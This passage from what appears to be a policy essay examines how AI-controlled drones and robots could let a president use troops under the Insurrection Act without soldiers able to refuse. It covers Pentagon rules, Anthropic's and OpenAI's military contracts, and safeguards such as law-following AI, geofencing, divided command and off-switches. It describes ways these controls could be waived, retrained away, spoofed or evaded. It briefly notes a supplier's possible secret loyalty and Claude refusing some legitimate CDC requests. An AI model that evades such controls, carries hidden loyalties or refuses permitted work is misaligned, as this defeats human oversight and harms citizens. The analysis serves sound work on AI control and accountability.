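3. The general who receives the order can ask for it in writing and ask what the troops are supposed to do once they arrive. Outright disobedience is riskier. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion that follows when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful order to use force at home. Experts quoted in *What Happens if the President Issues a Potentially Illegal Order* (2024) think that legality is the wrong way to approach the problem, because the Act may let the president get around the usual restrictions on troops.
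4. The colonel in charge of the 600 can take the long way round, or stop at a bridge as Cho's reinforcements did.
5. The soldiers in the square can push the crowd back gently. They must refuse if someone tells them to shoot peaceful people, some of whom may be their neighbors.
6. The captain at the door hears the order to keep the electors out. By now its purpose is obvious. Hundreds of soldiers can see what is happening, and most of them have phones.

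Refusals can delay the president long enough to matter even if none of them stops him. If the secretary delays him by two hours and the colonel by three, the electors may already have voted by the time his order is carried out.

If the president had 600 machines, a mix of drones and armed ground robots, that could do the same work, the lawyer and the secretary could still object. So could the general, if the machines took their orders from him. But the operation would no longer need the colonel on the road, anyone in the square with a neighbor in the crowd, or the captain at the door, so it could go ahead if the three remaining people agreed.

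Under the flawed command structure that Davidson and colleagues describe, the president could bypass the secretary and the general by sending orders directly to the machines. He might not need the lawyer either, if an AI adviser can draft a legal argument that the machines accept. Technicians could still switch the machines off, but they might be hundreds of miles away and not know what the machines are doing.

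At the door, the machines receive an order to exclude the electors because they belong to an unlawful combination and the president considers it necessary. Section 253 lets him take the measures he considers necessary, so a machine that follows the letter of the law might well comply. Machines are also easier to fool than people. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems will by default know much less about their situation than people do, and that someone could feed them false reports of recent events. If the president's staff said that a court had thrown out the election result, the captain could call her brother to check, but the machines may have no way to do so.

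No army could run the automated version today. In a clip that WBUR (2026) aired in March, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that current AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the dangers they describe depend on much more advanced AI than existed then.

However, automation could reduce the number of people a president needs long before it replaces them all. According to Small Wars Journal, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA found that one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time, and China soon announced that one soldier could control 200. At DARPA's ratio, six people could fly 600 drones. The drones could watch a crowd, frighten it or fire on it. But they couldn't check names at a door or carry away a protester who had sat down, so the president would still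 need many soldiers on the ground. The change is still worrying because a president can handpick six operators for loyalty much more easily than 600 soldiers.

### Could machines be a better check?

Human soldiers are an imperfect safeguard because they get frightened and misunderstand each other, as the Marines did when they fired into a house full of civilians in Los Angeles in 1992. A machine has no fear for its life and may leave better evidence. Forethought's article warns about automated government but argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and create records that other AI systems can check for suspicious behavior.

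Records help only if someone outside the president's control can read them in time. Forethought's article notes that government activities in these areas are often classified, that legislatures often lack access, and that contracts often require AI companies to keep no data. In the election example, a perfect log of what happened at the capitol door would help a prosecutor a year later, but it would not help the electors unless an alert reached a judge or a governor that afternoon. Even a later prosecution might fail, because the president might be immune and might have pardoned everyone else.

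Developers could also build machines that refuse illegal orders. Such machines would have one advantage over soldiers, who risk prison if they refuse. If the machines worked, the third step of the argument would fail, and automated forces might restrain a president more reliably than human ones.

It is unclear whether the military would buy AI systems that refuse illegitimate orders. Anthropic has written a document it calls a constitution to govern its Claude models, which compares Claude's refusal to help with illegitimate power grabs to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Defense Department.

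### Does a president need the Act?

In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025), Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, thinks that the military is no longer the only institution, or even the main one, that can coerce people on a large scale. If so, the argument about automated forces may focus on the wrong institution. Her best example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in early 2025. A small team took control of federal payroll, personnel and data systems. Within weeks, with some help from AI, it had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen or canceled billions of dollars in spending. Agencies that had resisted Trump in his first term complied quickly, "all without a shot fired". She fears that officials could use tax and Social Security records against private citizens in the same way.

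Presidents can also use armed civilian officials. Executive Functions' *Trump Threatens to Invoke the Insurrection Act* reports that almost 137,000 federal officials could carry firearms, make arrests or both in 2020. A president could send some of them to the state capitol without invoking the Act.

Brooks is right that rewriting the Act would not affect these methods, and automation could also remove the people who might refuse to carry them out. But cutting off salaries does not clear protesters from a square the same day. In Los Angeles, Trump already had armed immigration agents and still wanted troops. The Act also lets the president take a state's National Guard away from a governor who might otherwise use it to protect the electors. Brooks also warns that if Trump uses the military to suppress domestic protest, the United States may become the latest society to show that civilian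 control of the military does not guarantee democracy.

Not every deployment under the Act is a step toward a coup, though. Cleveland used soldiers to break a strike, and he left office on schedule. George H. W. Bush sent troops to Los Angeles in 1992 and lost an election six months later. If machines had done the same jobs, they might have treated people badly, but that alone would not have been a seizure of power.

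The election example becomes an attempted coup only when the president orders the troops to keep the electors out. Until then, he can point to a proclamation, a statute and a crowd that is actually blocking the doors. That makes it hard to design a machine that would refuse at the right moment. If its only instruction is never to help with a coup, it will probably clear the square, because that is not a coup. It then has to recognize that the order to keep the electors out is different, even though it comes from the same president and cites the same law.

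## What rules govern AI weapons used inside the United States?

The Defense Department currently writes most of its own rules for building and using AI weapons. Those rules partly determine whether the weapons would refuse the order at the capitol door.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. It does not require a person to approve each target. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, made the same point about the previous version, which never used the phrase "human in the loop".

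The directive requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar panel to approve them again before troops get them. Lawyers must check each weapon against domestic as well as international law.

The directive does not specifically address use inside the United States. Its closest provision requires new approval for a modified weapon if its mission, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those the reviewers had in mind. Commanders also may not use a weapon outside its approval. A robot that the panel approved for clearing trenches abroad would therefore seem to need another review before it was sent to a state capitol.

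But the deputy defense secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The human-judgment standard still applies under a waiver, but Forethought points out that the department could rescind the whole directive at any time. The president appoints the officials who would make either decision.

Semi-autonomous weapons also don't need the review, so six operators could use 600 drones without it if they chose the targets themselves. The directive doesn't cover unarmed machines, such as a row of robots blocking a door, and it doesn't bind other agencies. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it leaves out the CIA, and calls for limits on waivers and a national law on autonomous weapons.

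The department has had a stricter rule on armed drones inside the United States. Its 2010 directive on helping civilian authorities required the defense secretary's express approval for any drone and did not authorize armed ones. But the directive covered help that civilian authorities request, so a president who sent drones under the Insurrection Act over a governor's objection could argue that it did not apply. The president could also have the secretary change it. Civilian agencies also fly drones. In May 2020, Customs and Border Protection flew an unarmed Predator over protests in Minneapolis.

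According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, statutes restrict armed force in general, but to its authors' knowledge only department policy regulates autonomous weapons in particular. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to tell Congress about any change to Directive 3000.09 within thirty days after making it. In the election example, Congress could learn of the change weeks after the electors were supposed to vote. Forethought thinks the defense and intelligence bills are a realistic place to put limits, because Congress has to pass them every year.

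### Anthropic's two limits

Private companies supply much of the department's AI, so their contracts could in principle set limits that the law does not. Anthropic's terms for military customers included bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told the company in fall 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two bans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans.

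On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

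The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which disagreed. On August 27, District Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it, and that the designation under the first statute was baseless. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude under the second statute. With one judge dissenting, it found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

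On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's argument that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

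Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to restrain a president who invokes the Act. Lin's order leaves the department free to buy AI elsewhere, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's limits are also purely contractual. The company can't directly see how the department uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms, so if someone used Claude to run the machines at the capitol, Anthropic might learn about it from the news.

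The wording also leaves gaps, since "lethal autonomous warfare" may not describe machines that hold back a crowd without killing anyone. The surveillance limit would probably matter more because it could cover a system that monitors every protest in the country for grounds to invoke the Act.

The department's preferred phrase, "all lawful uses", sets no fixed limit. Once the president validly invokes the Insurrection Act, using AI to help troops police a protest presumably becomes lawful too.

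### What OpenAI's contract allows

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third against high-stakes automated decisions, but the contract language it published is narrower than those red lines.

One clause bars the department from using OpenAI's system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Insurrection Act is the main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, so the clause would bar soldiers from using OpenAI's models to police the sit-in at the immigration office until the president invoked the Insurrection Act. After that, the clause would probably allow it.

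The clause on weapons has a similar weakness. It forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its review and doesn't require human control over each target. OpenAI says the contract refers to the weapons and surveillance rules as they stand today, so the department couldn't loosen the limits by changing its policy. That helps if a future secretary rescinds the directive, but not if a president invokes the Insurrection Act, because the Act is already law.

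After critics complained of vagueness (The Intercept, 2026), OpenAI added a stronger term on March 2. It prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers, though the passage begins by describing the limit as "consistent with applicable laws".

OpenAI's technical arrangements are more promising than its wording. It runs its models in the cloud, controls the safety filters and involves its own security-cleared staff. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't provide for. This argument is stronger for a battlefield, where an enemy jams signals, than for an American city with good networks, where a model in the cloud could probably still pick faces out of video or direct the movements of other machines.

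Still, OpenAI could detect and block some abuses, which Anthropic could not, though OpenAI might be punished for doing so. In March a Pentagon official justified the label on Anthropic by warning that the company might shut off Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic did not have the access to do this, but OpenAI seems to have something close to that power under its arrangement. A company that used such power during a deployment the president called lawful would risk the same label, and the September ruling makes that threat more credible.

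### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Davidson and colleagues, like Forethought, recommend law-following AI, which refuses illegal orders no matter who gives them. The developer writes this rule into a document that describes how the model should behave, trains the model to follow it, and has independent groups look for situations where the model fails to do so.

The difficulty with the Insurrection Act is deciding what the law is. Davidson and colleagues find a danger in each of several ways a machine could interpret an unclear rule. If it follows what the people who wrote the rule meant, they can include hidden intentions. If it predicts how a court or committee would rule and always complies, that body could stage a coup itself. If it interprets the text itself, it may accept a loophole. Their firmest advice is to test machines on an enormous number of unusual cases before deployment.

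None of this is likely to stop the order to clear the square outside the capitol. A machine that applies section 253(2) literally would treat the order as lawful, and one that imitates judges would probably defer to the president as they do. The order to keep out the electors is easier to recognize as illegal, but the machine would have to identify these people as electors and confirm that no court has thrown out the result. It would need a source of court rulings that the president's staff cannot fake.

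With such a source, law-following AI could be very useful once a judge has ruled, because machines could stop as soon as an injunction arrived, even if their commander wanted to ignore it. They would be much less reliable without a ruling.

Anyone who can retrain the model can remove the rule. Davidson and colleagues warn that technical staff routinely adjust models during research, and that any adjustment could produce a model that ignores its original rules. They were somewhat reassured that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. That is much less reassuring after the Anthropic dispute, because the government can try to punish the supplier until it changes its terms.

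Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The stakes would be higher with AI soldiers. At Little Rock the governor and the president disagreed about who had the law on his side, and AI soldiers that refused to act whenever officials disagreed would have left nine students outside the school. Forethought accepts that such rules may slow the military's adoption of AI, and it takes seriously the risk of falling behind foreign rivals.

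### No autonomous weapons against people at home

Davidson and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, a complete ban on AI weapons firing on citizens inside the United States. Fully autonomous weapons could operate abroad, or inside the country against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. If people in the United States rebelled, only human soldiers would respond.

A ban on specific acts, such as shooting protesters, would work much better under the Insurrection Act than a rule that depends on whether the deployment is legal, because the machine would not have to decide whether the president had met the Act's conditions. The ban would apply even if every court agreed that the deployment was legal.

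But the ban needs careful drafting. If it covers only firing, the machines could still surround a crowd or block a doorway, which is nearly all the president's plan at the capitol requires. If it covers only fully autonomous weapons, it leaves out drones with human operators. The exception for invaders is also risky. In March 2025, Trump proclaimed that a Venezuelan gang was invading the United States so that he could deport people under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. A safer rule would forbid autonomous machines to use or threaten force against anyone inside the country but allow them to shoot down missiles and drones.

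If the ban were only a directive, the secretary could remove it. A statute would be harder to undo, but Congress would have to say that the ban applies even when the president invokes the Insurrection Act. Otherwise government lawyers would argue that section 253 overrides the ban because it gives the president a broad choice of means.

For now the ban would add very little expense, since human troops have been enough for every past deployment. It would become more expensive as machines replaced soldiers, because the country would have to keep enough human troops for an emergency as large as the one at the University of Mississippi in 1962. The expense is probably worth it, because human troops can refuse orders.

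Geofencing, one of the ideas Forethought lists, could enforce such a ban in software. The machine checks its location and won't operate, or won't use its weapons, inside a set boundary. Because this check doesn't require interpreting the law, a clever legal argument can't change the result.

However, someone has to be able to change a geofence's boundary, because the military trains at home and might have to defend a base there. Such boundaries can be easy to remove. In January 2025, the drone maker DJI stopped blocking flights in most restricted areas of the United States and gave pilots warnings instead. Jamming or false satellite signals can also keep a machine from determining its location correctly. Geofencing would be most useful if unlocking the machines required a code that the president's subordinates did not hold alone, and if using the code automatically alerted Congress and a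 court.

### More people in command

Another approach, suggested by Davidson and colleagues, is to leave small groups of machines under lower-ranking officers, so that a general can command a large force only through human subordinates. If each lieutenant at the capitol had twenty machines, the president would need thirty lieutenants to command his 600.

They would probably all obey the order to clear the square, as human troops would. But thirty people would then hear the order to keep out the electors, and it is harder to handpick thirty loyal officers than six operators. Forethought has a related idea, to cap the force any one person may command, but it is unclear where to set the cap, given that sixty soldiers once deposed a president of Dahomey. Davidson and colleagues also want several companies to supply the military's AI. That would protect against a supplier that builds a secret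 loyalty into its machines, but not against a president who gives his orders openly.

Dividing command makes it harder to use hundreds of machines as one coordinated swarm, which is a large part of their military value. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans, under a memo of November 30, to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with initial operations by October 1, 2027. The memo describes the new command's mission largely as building and supplying unmanned forces, so the command may not direct them in operations, but it could still end up controlling software and updates for machines throughout the military.

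Setting up a new unified command takes an act of Congress, which gives Congress a chance to attach limits on domestic use. Under the memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Either way, the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice by January 7, 2027. By then Democrats will control the Senate, and they could ask the nominee to commit publicly to rules for domestic use.

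For swarms that have to act together, Davidson and colleagues propose that several people approve an order before it takes effect, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective. They also propose possibly letting a court veto illegal orders. Requiring several approvals is a weaker safeguard if the president can fire all the approvers, because he can replace any who object, though that takes time he may not have.

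Requiring a judge's approval has a precedent in the certificate that George Washington needed from a judge during the Whiskey Rebellion. A modern judge who defers to the president would probably approve clearing the square. But if each new objective needs approval, the president would have to ask again before keeping the electors out, and no honest judge would agree. Requiring approval is safer than allowing a veto, because the president could avoid a veto by not showing the judge the order.

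Requiring a judge's approval would cause delay. In Kavanaugh's example of a mob about to storm a courthouse, people could die while officials looked for a judge. A duty judge reachable by phone at any hour, as for urgent search warrants, would shorten the delay. Human troops could also respond in the meantime without a judge's approval, which is another reason to keep enough of them. A president would probably object that the requirement interferes with his power as commander in chief. Congress could cite its own constitutional power over calling out the militia and the certificate it required in 1792. That argument is weaker for regular troops, whom the 1792 law did not mention.

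### Off-switches

Davidson and colleagues also want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch under human control, built into the machine in simple code so that it works even if the AI has learned the wrong thing. Directive 3000.09 already requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon. These measures guard against malfunctions, but the machines at the capitol are doing what the president wants, and their operators work for him.

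To restrain the president, someone outside his control would need the power to shut off the AI weapons. A governor could act quickly, but might also have used that power against the federal forces enforcing desegregation at Little Rock. A judge would be more neutral but slower. Whoever held the power would face the same problem as a soldier, because clearing the square looks legal and the illegal order might come only minutes before the electors' deadline.

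The military would have good reasons to resist giving a judge a switch that turns off its weapons. An enemy could steal the codes and disable an army, or jam the signal so that no one could use the switch. The Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic might turn off Claude in the middle of an operation suggests that it would object to a judge having similar power. A switch that works only inside the United States would be easier to justify because it wouldn't affect forces abroad, but it would rely on the same location checks as a geofence.
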